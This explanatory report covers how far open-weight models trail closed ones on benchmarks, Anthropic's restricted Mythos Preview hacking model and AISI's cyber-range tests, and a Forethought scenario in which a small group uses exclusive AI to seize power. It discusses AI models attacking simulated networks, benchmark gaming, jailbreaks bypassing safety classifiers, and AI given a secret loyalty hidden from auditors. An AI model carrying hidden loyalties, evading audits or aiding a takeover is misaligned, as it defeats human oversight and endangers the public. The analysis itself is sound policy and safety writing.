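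The 93-day lag runs from the release of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, so a newer closed model doesn't change it. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 368 on the Progress Index, 31 points more than Kimi, but the lag measures only the age of the level that Kimi matched. A separate figure in points is needed to show how far ahead the leader has moved.

The best score among closed models also rises in jumps, so a small difference in score can change the lag by months. Amazon's Ergo scored 323, 14 points below Kimi. Ergo's match is Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released 84 days before Fable 5.1.

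### Epoch's estimates and SemiAnalysis's objection

Models eventually score so well on any given test that it no longer distinguishes between them, so comparing them over several years requires a scale that links old tests to new ones. IT之家's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* explains that the Progress Index covers the main language models since November 2022 and borrows its approach from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, produces the ECI. Its statistical method estimates each model's ability and each test's difficulty from the scores of models that took overlapping sets of tests.

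Epoch AI earlier estimated that the best open-weight models were three months behind on average, or about 7 ECI points. In May 2026 Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI found an average lag of four months, or 8 points, since January. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes this as a slight widening since October 2025. The timing of a few releases could account for a change this small.

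The lag can also change quickly. *How far behind is open-source AI?* applies the same look-back method to Artificial Analysis's other scale, the Intelligence Index, and puts DeepSeek V3, released in December 2024, 9.8 months behind. DeepSeek released R1 the following month, and by Raschka's count it was 130 days (about 4.3 months) behind. The two scales differ, but much of the improvement was real, because DeepSeek had turned V3's base model into a reasoning model. By June 2026 the best open-weight model was 3.4 months behind.

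In SemiAnalysis's *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue against measuring every model with one fixed set of benchmarks, because each benchmark was designed to tell apart the models of its time. They divide the history of language models into three eras: early scaling, reasoning, and agentic models, which carry out long tasks with tools. For the first era, they compared Meta's Llama 2 with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on tests such as solving short word problems and writing single programming functions. They ran most of the tests themselves, using software and hardware from the time of each open model's release.

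The researchers found that a frontier developer jumps ahead at the start of each era and others then work out what it did. In each new era, open-weight models took half as long as in the previous one to match that era's first closed model. But three eras provide only two such comparisons, and the result depends on which models the researchers chose. Catch-up time also differs from Epoch's lag, because by the time an open model matches the closed model that began an era, the leader has usually released better ones. Catch-up times could therefore halve while open models stayed three or four months behind the current leader.

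Cloutier and colleagues also point out that models with equal scores can differ in usefulness. In their view, nobody did economically valuable work with R1, whereas Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM-5.3 can do many of the coding tasks on which Anthropic built its revenue. If they are right, the 130-day figure for R1 understates how far behind open-weight models were in practice.

### The wider gap on version 5 of the Intelligence Index

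Public benchmarks may make followers look closer to the leader than they are. A developer can train a model on published questions, or on many similar ones, and the model then scores better on the test than on unfamiliar work. This can also happen by accident when web pages used for training contain copies of the questions.

In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) added tests with private questions to its Intelligence Index "to prevent gaming". Version 5, published on 27 October, went much further. IT之家 reports that 60% of its weight comes from private test sets or hidden answers. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 on version 4.3 and 46 on version 5, while Claude Opus 5.5, the leader on version 4.3, scored 58 on both, so the gap grew from 3 points to 12.

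*How far behind are open models?*, an essay by researchers who run the private benchmark WeirdML, reached a similar result using entirely separate public and private tests. Both kinds of test showed the same trend, but the public ones understated the gap by almost a factor of two. If that correction applied to Kimi K3.1 Pro, its 64-day lag would become about four months.

The strongest evidence comes from Moonshot's own table of scores, which IT之家 reproduced. It includes two versions of Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a collection of very hard academic questions. HLE-Diamond is a refined and updated set of 1,000 questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *AI Model Evaluations*.

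| Model | Original HLE | HLE-Diamond | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (open) | 51.1% | 39.4% | −11.7 |
| GLM-5.3 (open) | 43.0% | 25.1% | −17.9 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash 1017 (open) | 42.6% | 21.6% | −21.0 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (closed) | 57.6% | 55.1% | −2.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (closed) | 59.8% | 60.9% | +1.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra (closed) | 53.6% | 65.8% | +12.2 |

All three open models scored much lower on the new set, while the closed models kept their scores or improved. Moonshot had no reason to exaggerate this, and Artificial Analysis measured an even larger difference on HLE-Diamond, where Kimi scored 37% and Opus 68%.

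### Memorised questions or harder ones?

Memorisation would produce this pattern, because a model that had learned the published answers would lose that advantage when the questions changed. Removing faulty and easy questions from a test can also produce it. Suppose 20% of the original questions have wrong answer keys, so no model scores on them, 30% are easy enough for every model to answer, and 50% are hard. A strong model that solves 60% of the hard questions scores 60% overall, and a weaker one that solves 30% of them scores 45%. If the new set contains only the hard questions, the strong model still scores 60% but the weaker one drops to 30%. The gap doubles from 15 to 30 points, even though neither model had seen any of the questions.

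HLE-Diamond is also a public test. If secrecy were the main reason for the wider gap on version 5, Kimi should trail Opus by more on the private tests than on the public ones. As a rough check, the table multiplies the difference between the two models' scores on each test, as reported by Moonshot, by that test's share of the index, as published by Artificial Analysis. For AA-Briefcase, a test of long office projects, Artificial Analysis first converts the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

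| Test and share of the index | Questions | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Opus 5.5 | Contribution to the 12-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench-Science (15%) | Public | 38.1% | 63.3% | 3.8 |
| HLE-Diamond (10%) | Public | 39.4% | 60.9% | 2.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (10%) | Public | 65.7% | 66.4% | 0.1 |
| GDP.pdf (5%) | Public | 34.6% | 30.6% | −0.2 |
| AA-Briefcase (15%) | Private | 1,678 | 1,803 | 0.9 |
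| AutomationBench-AA (5%) | Private | 73.3% | 69.5% | −0.2 |
| FrontierCode, CritPt and AA-Omniscience (40%) | Private or hidden answers | – | – | 5.4 (the remainder) |

The public tests make up 40% of the index but account for about half of the gap. On average, Kimi trails Opus by 14 or 15 points on the public tests and by about 10 on the private ones. This split is approximate because Moonshot's figures differ from Artificial Analysis's by several points on some tests, but it does not suggest that the gap comes mainly from private questions.

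The difficulty of the test seems to matter more. Easy tests can hide differences between models. On GPQA Diamond, a science test that Artificial Analysis dropped in September, all six models in the HLE table score between 91.7% and 96.1%, including DeepSeek's and OpenAI's, which are 44 points apart on HLE-Diamond. Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) showed that the gap on the hardest tests was already wide in the spring. The best open models were then 6 points behind GPT-5.5 on the whole index, but on CritPt, a test of research-level physics, they scored 4–12% and GPT-5.5 scored 27%.

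There is also some sign that developers prepare for particular tests. Moonshot AI's earlier K3 scored 85.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a public test of command-line work, but only 12.6% on the much harder version 4.0. A few months later, K3.1 Pro scored 67% on version 4.0, the highest of any model in Artificial Analysis's own runs. But on FrontierCode 2.0, a private programming test, K3.1 Pro scored 25.5%, slightly below the 28% of DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, which had scored only 42.3% on Terminal-Bench 4.0.

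Moonshot may have trained K3.1 Pro on many tasks like those in Terminal-Bench, which measures whether the finished work passes automated tests. FrontierCode instead measures whether a software project's maintainers would accept the change, and a change that fails any essential check scores zero. A model can be good at writing code that runs without being good at writing code that maintainers would accept.

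Poor hosting is a less likely explanation here. *How far behind are open models?* notes that people running private tests on Chinese models often protect their questions by using outside hosting companies, some of which run the models badly. But Artificial Analysis tested K3.1 Pro before Moonshot published its weights, when probably only Moonshot could serve it.

Harder and less familiar work therefore probably explains most of the change from 3 points to 12, and preparation for well-known tests explains some of the rest. Distillation could also contribute, since a student model improves mainly at the kinds of task its developer gave the teacher. K3.1 Pro also trails some closed models in real use. Agent Arena, which ranks models on long tasks that users bring themselves, placed it 13th overall and first among open-weight models after more than 17,500 sessions. It counts signals such as complaints,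 corrections and failed commands, and users' own tasks are harder to prepare for than a published test.

### What else distorts the lag

The 64-day count starts when the public could first use Fable 5.1. As Raschka acknowledges, developers may reach these scores earlier with private models, which would make the true lag longer.

Other choices make the lag look too long. Moonshot opened K3.1 Pro on its API on 23 October, 52 days after the release of Fable 5.1, and published the weights 12 days later. The full 64 days is the right lag for someone who wants the weights, but 52 days better measures how far Moonshot itself was behind. Chance can also exaggerate the lag, because the first model to pass a given score has often had a lucky result. *How far behind are open models?* points out that this favours closed models if testers run more of them.

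Test conditions could favour either side. Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, notes that Epoch and the US government's testing body, CAISI, run programming tests in simple standard set-ups instead of the software that developers train their models to work in. The Intelligence Index is mostly in English, so it may miss a Chinese model's strengths in Chinese.

None of these lags accounts for how long a model takes to finish a task or how much it costs to run. When Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Kimi K3 on AA-Briefcase, the model took 56 minutes per task on average, about 2.5 times as long as Claude Fable 5. It needed 83 turns and wrote 120,000 tokens per task. A company that wants quick answers would consider K3 further behind than its score suggests.

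Kimi may be much cheaper to use than closed models. Moonshot charges $10 per million output tokens for K3.1 Pro, a third less than it charged for K3, Metro Libre reports. At that price, 120,000 output tokens cost $1.20, not counting the input. Opus 5.5 costs about $10 per task on the Intelligence Index at its highest effort setting and about $1 at its lowest, where it scores 23 points lower. The tasks differ, so these prices aren't directly comparable, but a user with a fixed budget might get better results from Kimi than from a closed model that ranks above it.

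### What the holder of the weights still needs

Someone who downloads K3.1 Pro gets the model behind these scores but not Moonshot's service. K3.1 Pro is as large as K3, for which Moonshot recommended at least 64 accelerators, and the operator also has to set up the software well. Pipeshift's *How to Use and Deploy Kimi K3* warns that the speed of Moonshot's API is no guide to the speed another operator will get. For coding work, Moonshot's system can reuse earlier calculations for more than 90% of the text it receives, and a new operator with different customers may reuse far less.

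The weights also come without the full training recipe needed to make the next model. The Tribune's *Chinas Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports that Moonshot used far more compute to turn K3 into K3.1 Pro than in the equivalent stage of K3's training. Someone with K3's weights could have tried the same upgrade, but would have needed that much compute, plus training tasks from hundreds of fields. Without these, they fall behind until Moonshot or somebody else publishes another model.

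### American and Chinese open-weight models

In April 2026, the ten highest-scoring open-weight models on the Intelligence Index all came from Chinese companies. American companies began to catch up in October. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, estimates that Meta's Muse Spark Open and a model from the start-up Reflection roughly halved the gap between the best American and Chinese open models. Excluding those two, he counts more than 20 Chinese models better than any Western open-weight model. Amazon released Ergo on 1 December, and by Raschka's figures it was 84 days behind Kimi K3.1 Pro.

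Amazon and Meta have far more chips than Moonshot, so a lack of chips can't explain why the American open models trail. American companies mostly keep their best models closed. Meta introduced Muse Wonder, a stronger closed model, days before it published Muse Spark Open. Lambert thinks Muse Spark Open is an older Muse model with extra safety training. The lag of open-weight models therefore depends on what companies are willing to publish as well as on what they can build. If Moonshot stopped publishing, the lag would grow by a day every day until another company released a better open-weight model, even if Moonshot's unpublished models kept improving.

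The Chinese models' lag behind closed American ones is harder to explain by choice alone. Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and that Chinese models trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven. US limits on chip exports probably explain part of the lag, but American companies also started earlier and have more money. Despite the limits, Chinese developers have come within a few months of the frontier, and Moonshot increased the compute it used for K3.1 Pro.

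Chip controls limit how many customers a Chinese company can serve more than they limit who can use its models. K3 took nearly an hour per task partly because Moonshot's own API was slow, which may reflect a shortage of chips. But once Moonshot published the weights, companies elsewhere could run K3 on hardware that Moonshot might not be allowed to buy. Eleven providers now offer it through an API. Tighter controls could slow Moonshot's next model without making the current one harder to get outside China.

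### What "three months behind" means for exclusive access

On 3 December anyone could download a model whose overall score had first been available to paying customers 93 days earlier. If Anthropic had exclusive access to that level of ability after Fable 5.1 went on sale, it lasted days rather than three months. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra two days after Fable 5.1, and Astra beats it on many of the tests in Moonshot's table.

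Until K3.1 Pro was released on 4 November, anyone who wanted this level of ability had to use one of a few companies' APIs, on that company's terms. A government could also have cut off most users by giving orders to those companies, as the US government did with Anthropic in June. The release made both kinds of control much less effective for general-purpose work.

The developers of closed models also kept their lead. By 13 November Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 65 on the Intelligence Index, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. That was 19 points above K3.1 Pro's October score of 46. A company that needs the best available model still has to buy it from a closed developer, and open-weight models will probably take months to match Fable 5.2's score.

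An overall score also averages over abilities that reach open-weight models at very different speeds. On a furniture-assembly test of visual and spatial reasoning, open-weight models trail closed ones by about seven months, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. The lag is different for hacking, partly because Moonshot removed cybersecurity data from K3.1 Pro's training. On Terminal-Bench-Science, which tests scientific computing, Moonshot reports 68.1% for GPT-6 Astra, 38.1% for K3.1 Pro and less than 16% for the DeepSeek and Zhipu models.

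## Claude Mythos Preview: how long a restricted capability stayed exclusive

Developers sometimes hold back one ability, and hacking is the main example. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the predecessor of Mythos 5, and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Mythos Preview was unusually good at finding flaws in software and writing exploits, which are programs that use a flaw to break in. Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations so they could repair important software before attackers had anything similar.

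The restricted release of Mythos Preview is close to a natural experiment on exclusive access. Outsiders could not query the model, so they had little chance to distil it, and no theft of its weights is publicly known. Rivals had to reach the same level mostly through their own work. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos Preview and several rival models on the same simulated attack, which makes their abilities easier to compare.

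### Who got access

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists 11 partners in the programme of the same name: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits for using the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

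No government was among the named partners. Anthropic said it was discussing the model's offensive and defensive abilities with US officials, and it gave AISI access for testing. Anthropic did not say whether any military or intelligence agency could use the model.

On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, bringing it to about 200 members. The new members included suppliers of power, water and healthcare, and each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before joining. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), a successful attack on any new member's codebase could be catastrophic, and for most of them it could affect more than 100 million people. Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. On that estimate, at most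 about one in a thousand had access.

### The 32-step test

A cyber range is a simulated network for practising attacks. AISI's range "The Last Ones" imitates a company network of about 20 machines, divided into four sections. The model starts with access to the network and has to complete a chain of 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking over all of it. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the chain. Each attempt in the table could use up to 100 million tokens.

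| Model | AISI's result published | Complete attacks | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April | 0 of 10 | 16 |
| Mythos Preview, earlier version | April | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | May | 6 of 10 | – |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | May | 3 of 10 | – |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | July | 1 of 10 | 17 |

The April results come from AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* and the May results from its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. AISI tested Kimi K3 together with CAISI, its American counterpart.

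Ten attempts are enough to show that a model can complete the attack, but they give only a rough estimate of how often it would succeed. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%, and six with a rate from 26% to 88%. If two equally good models made ten attempts each and succeeded nine times in total, chance alone would split the successes six to three, or more unevenly, about 37% of the time. The newer Mythos Preview may therefore be no more reliable on this range than GPT-5.5. The average number of steps completed is more informative because it includes progress made in failed attempts.

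The newer version also did better on AISI's second range, "Cooling Tower". It completed the range in three of ten attempts, which no other model had done. The earlier version had got stuck on it.

Both ranges are easier to attack than a well-run company's network, because no defenders respond to an attack and a model is not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded in April that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but AISI could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

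### How exclusive access ended

Exclusive access to Mythos Preview's abilities ended at different times for different people. The table counts days from Anthropic's announcement.

| Date in 2026 | Day | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | 0 | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing |
| April | 23 at most | OpenAI's GPT-5.5 appears |
| 2 June | 56 | Anthropic admits about 150 more organisations |
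| 9 June | 63 | Anthropic gives Mythos 5 to selected partners and Fable 5, with most hacking blocked, to the public |
| 9 July | 93 | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to everyone |
| 23 July | 107 | British and American testers report that Kimi K3 is well behind the leaders in hacking |
| Late September | About 170 | Anthropic warns that the open-weight GLM-5.3 rivals Mythos in hacking |
| 6 October | 182 | Anthropic invites security teams to apply for three levels of access |
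| 4 November | 211 | Moonshot publishes Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights, after removing hacking data from its training |

### The second closed developer

GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete The Last Ones. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI found GPT-5.5's hacking ability similar to Mythos Preview's. By that measure, Anthropic's public lead lasted less than a month.

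But GPT-5.5 matched only the earlier version of Mythos Preview. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) explains that Glasswing's members received a much stronger version in April. Epoch AI combined about 15 hacking benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model writes exploits, and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. The members' version was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% range of three to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with a range of one to five. The gap between the central estimates is about four months of ordinary progress, but the ranges overlap.

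OpenAI caught up faster than that. In July, its GPT-5.6 Sol outperformed Mythos 5, Anthropic's improved successor to Mythos Preview, on The Last Ones, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. Anthropic's public lead over OpenAI therefore lasted between three weeks and three months, depending on which version of Mythos Preview one counts.

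Counting from the day the capability existed would give a different figure. Many partners had been using Mythos Preview for several weeks before the announcement, and Anthropic must have had it for longer. OpenAI had also finished GPT-5.6 some time before 9 July, but government pressure delayed its release. These two hidden periods partly cancel out, but outsiders don't know how long either was.

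General progress in AI may explain the short lead. AISI considers hacking ability a by-product of models getting better at programming and at working on their own. If so, OpenAI would have reached a similar level by improving its own programming models, without having to discover what Anthropic had done. Progress was also fast across the field. In February, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both exceeded that trend.

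### General customers

Anthropic gave its ordinary customers a model of this class after 63 days, when it released Fable 5 with most of the model's hacking ability blocked. Soon afterward, the June export order temporarily interrupted their access.

In November, almost eight months after the April announcement, Anthropic still offered its newest models in a public and a restricted version, and did not sell unrestricted hacking ability to ordinary account holders. Its *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes Mythos 5.2 as the same model as the public Fable 5.2, but available only to vetted organisations.

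In October, Anthropic made the capability easier to apply for by expanding its Cyber Verification Program, which offers security professionals three levels of access. It also moved Glasswing's members into a level called Specialized Access. The price fell too. Mythos Preview was to cost $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens after the credits ran out, while Mythos 5.2 starts at $8 and $40, about a third as much.

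Without their safeguards, Anthropic's public models had meanwhile become better at hacking than Mythos Preview, the model it withheld in April. On CyScenarioBench, which tests complete attacks, Mythos Preview scored 29.2%, while Claude Opus 5.5, a model anyone can buy, scored 67.6% with its safeguards switched off. The tasks may have changed between the two tests, but the difference is large. Only the classifiers now keep general customers from using this capability, and a jailbreak that completely bypassed the classifiers would give those customers a more capable hacking model than Mythos Preview.

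### Anyone with the hardware

An open-weight model has no such classifiers once someone runs it on their own machines. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated how long open models take to catch up with closed ones in hacking, by matching two leading open models with earlier closed models.

On 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 matched models released four months earlier. On the ranges, which require a long chain of steps, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released just under seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind on the short tasks, but on The Last Ones it did worse than a non-frontier model released seven months earlier. AISI trusts the short tasks more because it has many of them and only a few ranges. For most of 2025, AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months.

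The open models also cost less to run. At the developers' advertised prices, an attempt on a range cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 with either of the two Claude Opus models. Safeguards hardly hindered the tests. When DeepSeek's model refused some tasks, AISI asked again.

Four to seven months after 7 April would fall between early August and early November. AISI warned against using its figures this way because Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made unusually large jumps that open models might not repeat on the same schedule.

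Kimi K3 had not repeated these results in July. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) places it significantly below the newest frontier models at writing exploits and at attacking the simulated company. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% on ExploitBench, a set of 41 real flaws, while the leading American models scored 76.2%. The American models could run any code on the target in 20 of the 41 cases, and Kimi K3 in none.

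Kimi K3 succeeded on The Last Ones once in ten attempts, compared with three successes for Mythos Preview in April, but chance could easily explain the difference. The average number of steps is a better guide. Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps, well short of Mythos Preview's 22 and the 28.5 that the leading American models averaged by July. Its average is about the same as the 16 steps of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released five months before Kimi K3, so the result fits AISI's range of four to seven months.

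If Anthropic's September warning about GLM-5.3 was right, an open-weight model matched Mythos Preview in less than six months. A match by late September is plausible, given how quickly earlier open models caught up, but no independent test has confirmed it. Anthropic competes with Zhipu, the developer of GLM-5.3, and AISI does not appear to have published a range result for the model.

### Moonshot's removal of hacking data

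Moonshot AI removed hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training text and reinforcement learning tasks but kept general programming, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. Moonshot said it did not want to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

On Moonshot's internal hacking test, the filtering raised K3.1 Pro's failure rate from 9.5% to 19%, but the model still did better than the ordinary K3. Nobody outside the company has verified the figures.

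A modest effect makes sense if hacking ability is mostly a by-product of programming skill. A developer that removed enough to prevent hacking would probably have a model that programmers didn't want. Anyone with the weights and enough chips can also train the model further on hacking problems and recover at least part of what Moonshot removed. The measure probably delays some attackers, particularly those who would use the model unmodified, but it is not a substitute for withholding the weights.

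Moonshot may also have had a legal reason. The week before the announcement, China had proposed banning the export of AI technology that generates malware and restricting tools that help find vulnerabilities.

### OpenAI's limits on GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had criticised what he called "fear-based marketing" around restricted releases, according to Developments Today's *New benchmark results narrow the distance between AI safety narratives and measured*. OpenAI nonetheless offered GPT-5.5-Cyber, a specialised version of GPT-5.5, only through a limited programme called Daybreak, as Leicht's *Cut Off* points out. In September the company rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical", the highest level on its scale of hacking risk, and limited the model's strongest cyber features to a small group.

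OpenAI tightened these limits in November, when it released GPT-6.2 Astra. Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, quotes OpenAI's plan to limit a version that refuses fewer hacking requests to a smaller group, approved separately under the name Daybreak Red. Each approval covers a particular field and use, and OpenAI monitors what users do. The company had noticed that its new models were easier to jailbreak than earlier ones and adjusted what they refuse, which may help explain the caution. It was unclear whether the new model was better at hacking. AISI placed it at the frontier, but the security firm Irregular found no improvement over GPT-6 Astra.

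Anthropic widened access to its strongest hacking models in the same autumn that OpenAI narrowed access to its own. A security team that one company turns down can try the other, so each has less power over defenders than Anthropic had in April. But both companies are American, and each decides for itself whom to approve.

### Did defenders use the time?

Anthropic restricted access to give defenders time to repair their software. By 2 June, Glasswing's first members had found more than 10,000 serious or critical flaws. Mythos Preview had also found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and a 16-year-old one in FFmpeg, a widely used video program. Automated tools had run the faulty line in FFmpeg five million times without catching it. Maintainers had repaired both flaws by the day of the announcement.

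Public records are consistent with this. Epoch AI counted the serious and critical vulnerabilities recorded for 21 notable organisations. The count was about 2.4 times the 2025 baseline in April and about 3.6 times in May. Palo Alto Networks said that frontier models, including OpenAI's, had done the equivalent of a year's security testing in under three weeks.

These figures don't show that Mythos Preview was needed to find the flaws. Anthropic's credits paid for extensive searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with equal funding. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, had already used several AI scanners. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better than the earlier tools. Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview was clearly a large advance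 in writing exploits, but that its advantage in finding flaws may lie mainly in raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws matter.

Finding a flaw also protects nobody until someone writes a repair and users install it. Anthropic said in June that checking, reporting and repairing flaws had become the bottleneck. No public figure shows how many of the 10,000 flaws the members had repaired by the time rivals caught up. The early access clearly helped some defenders, but it is unknown how much safer it made software in general.

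### Who decides who can protect themselves

The main criticism of Project Glasswing is that a private company decided which organisations could protect themselves first. The company answered to no public authority for its choice, and there were no agreed rules for what counts as critical. Leicht describes how security start-ups and the governments of American allies found only a limited selection of US corporations on the list of partners. Two of those partners, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, sell security products, so start-ups competing with them lacked a tool that their rivals could use.

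Much of the benefit reached outsiders. When Linux maintainers repair a flaw, every user can install the repair, including a hospital that has never dealt with Anthropic. But these repairs don't fix flaws in the hospital's own software or mistakes in its network setup, and AISI found that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended networks.

Releasing the model to everyone would not have been fairer in practice, because attackers would have got it on the same day as the hospital, and they need only one unpatched flaw. A staged release was probably the better choice in April, when Anthropic could still expect a few months' lead. The argument for staged release is weaker once rivals sell or publish the same capability, because refusing a defender then no longer keeps it from attackers.

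Anthropic suggested that an independent body, with members from companies and governments, might eventually run such work. Leicht doubts that more government involvement would make access fairer. An intelligence agency that keeps a stock of unpatched software flaws would want to know which of them a new model can find, and might use them before the patches arrive. A government could also withhold access from allies during a trade dispute. Leicht suggests that allies offer American companies cheap energy and sites for data centres in return for contractual guarantees of access.

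The June order supported his worry about depending on Washington, since Anthropic's foreign partners had to wait longer than American ones to get Mythos 5 back.

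## What a lead of months is worth to whoever holds it

Anthropic's lead in hacking lasted between a few weeks and about six months, depending on the rival, and open-weight models trail closed ones by a few months in general ability. The danger of such a lead depends on what its holder can do before it ends. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, considers the most serious possibility, which is that a few people, or even one, might use exclusive access to very advanced AI to take over a country, including an established democracy.

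### From exclusive access to a coup

In the scenario, AI systems surpass the best human experts in the skills that matter most for seizing power, such as weapons design, hacking, persuasion and political strategy. Forethought stresses that such systems would have to be far more capable than the models available when it wrote.

In the first step, fewer projects remain at the frontier. Training becomes so expensive that few organisations can pay for it. Once AI can do AI research, the first project to automate its own work may get further ahead of the rest. A government may also merge the leading projects to keep them secure. A project with a long enough lead can extend it by buying up chips, sabotaging its competitors or lobbying for restrictions on them.

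In the second step, access narrows inside the leading project. In 2025 many employees could use versions of new models with few safeguards, and the public got a restricted version some months later. Forethought expects developers to keep dangerous abilities even from most of their staff. But a chief executive could demand unrestricted use to work faster, and a head of state could demand it for national security. A company whose AI systems do the research also no longer has to give human researchers the best model.

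The third step is that this small group would have a very large workforce. Forethought estimates that by 2030 a leading company could afford to run millions or even billions of copies of a human-level system, if each copy used computation as efficiently as a human brain. The copies would work day and night, and the group would not have to recruit or persuade them, whereas conspirators have always needed other people, any of whom might refuse or talk.

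The last step leads from these abilities to power, by one of several routes.

| Route | What the group uses AI for | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking the armed forces | Finding many flaws at once, then disabling some military robots and taking over others | A military that already relies on autonomous weapons |
| Building weapons in secret | Designing and making them without human workers | Automated factories, and authorities that don't notice |
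| A conventional coup or gradual takeover | Strategy, propaganda, legal loopholes and false messages to commanders | Usually, plotters who already hold some office |

Exclusive access also makes two related dangers worse. A leader could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him, or the head of an AI company could give its models a secret loyalty. That loyalty would be hard to find if the company's AI was much better at hiding it than the auditors' AI at detecting it.

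A coup can succeed with control of only part of the army. In the AXRP interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which argues that soldiers mainly want to avoid fighting each other and to end up on the winning side. Plotters therefore try to convince every unit that the others have already accepted the new government, for example by capturing a radio station and announcing victory. Davidson thinks a tenth of the forces could be enough if the rest did nothing.

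The decisive part of a coup can be over within days, but preparation takes longer, so the length of the lead needed depends on the route. Secretly building an army of drones within a few months seems the least plausible, since factories, materials and testing all take time. Hacking autonomous weapons is faster, but armed forces would first have to deploy them widely. Political strategy needs no new hardware, but Forethought admits that nobody knows how far AI can surpass people at it.

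### Decisive strategic advantage and the atomic monopoly

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a decisive strategic advantage as a lead in technology and other resources large enough for its holder to dominate the whole world. A group could seize one country with a much smaller lead, but people who took over the country with the best AI might then gain a decisive strategic advantage over all the others.

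Bostrom argued that the outcome depends on how the leader's head start compares with the time AI takes to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If this transition takes days or weeks, the first project will probably finish before the second begins. If it takes decades, several projects will probably go through it at the same time. If it takes months or a few years, either could happen. To judge how long head starts usually last, he looked at earlier races between states. The dates of four of those races show how much the lags varied.

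| Achievement | First | Second | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | United States, July 1945 | Soviet Union, August 1949 | 49 months |
| Hydrogen bomb | United States, November 1952 | Soviet Union, August 1953 | 9 months |
| Satellite | Soviet Union, October 1957 | United States, January 1958 | 4 months |
| Person in space | Soviet Union, April 1961 | United States, May 1961 | Under 1 month |

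The length of some of these leads depends on what counts as the same achievement. The Soviet bomb of 1953 had a weaker design than the American one, and the Soviet Union did not test a comparable weapon until November 1955. The first Soviet cosmonaut orbited the Earth, but the first American in space did not.

The American atomic monopoly was the longest of these leads, but it ended in 1949, sooner than many in Washington expected. In 1948 the CIA thought the most likely date for a Soviet bomb was mid-1953. Spies had given Soviet scientists details of the American design, and the first Soviet bomb was closely based on it. The Soviets still needed years to build reactors and produce plutonium, much as someone with a stolen training recipe would still need chips.

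The United States did not use those four years to dominate the world, although some urged it to act. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) recalls that Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union. But America had only about a dozen bombs in 1947, too few to be sure of defeating a country that size, and the Soviet army could have overrun much of Western Europe in response. Many Americans would also have opposed attacking a recent ally.

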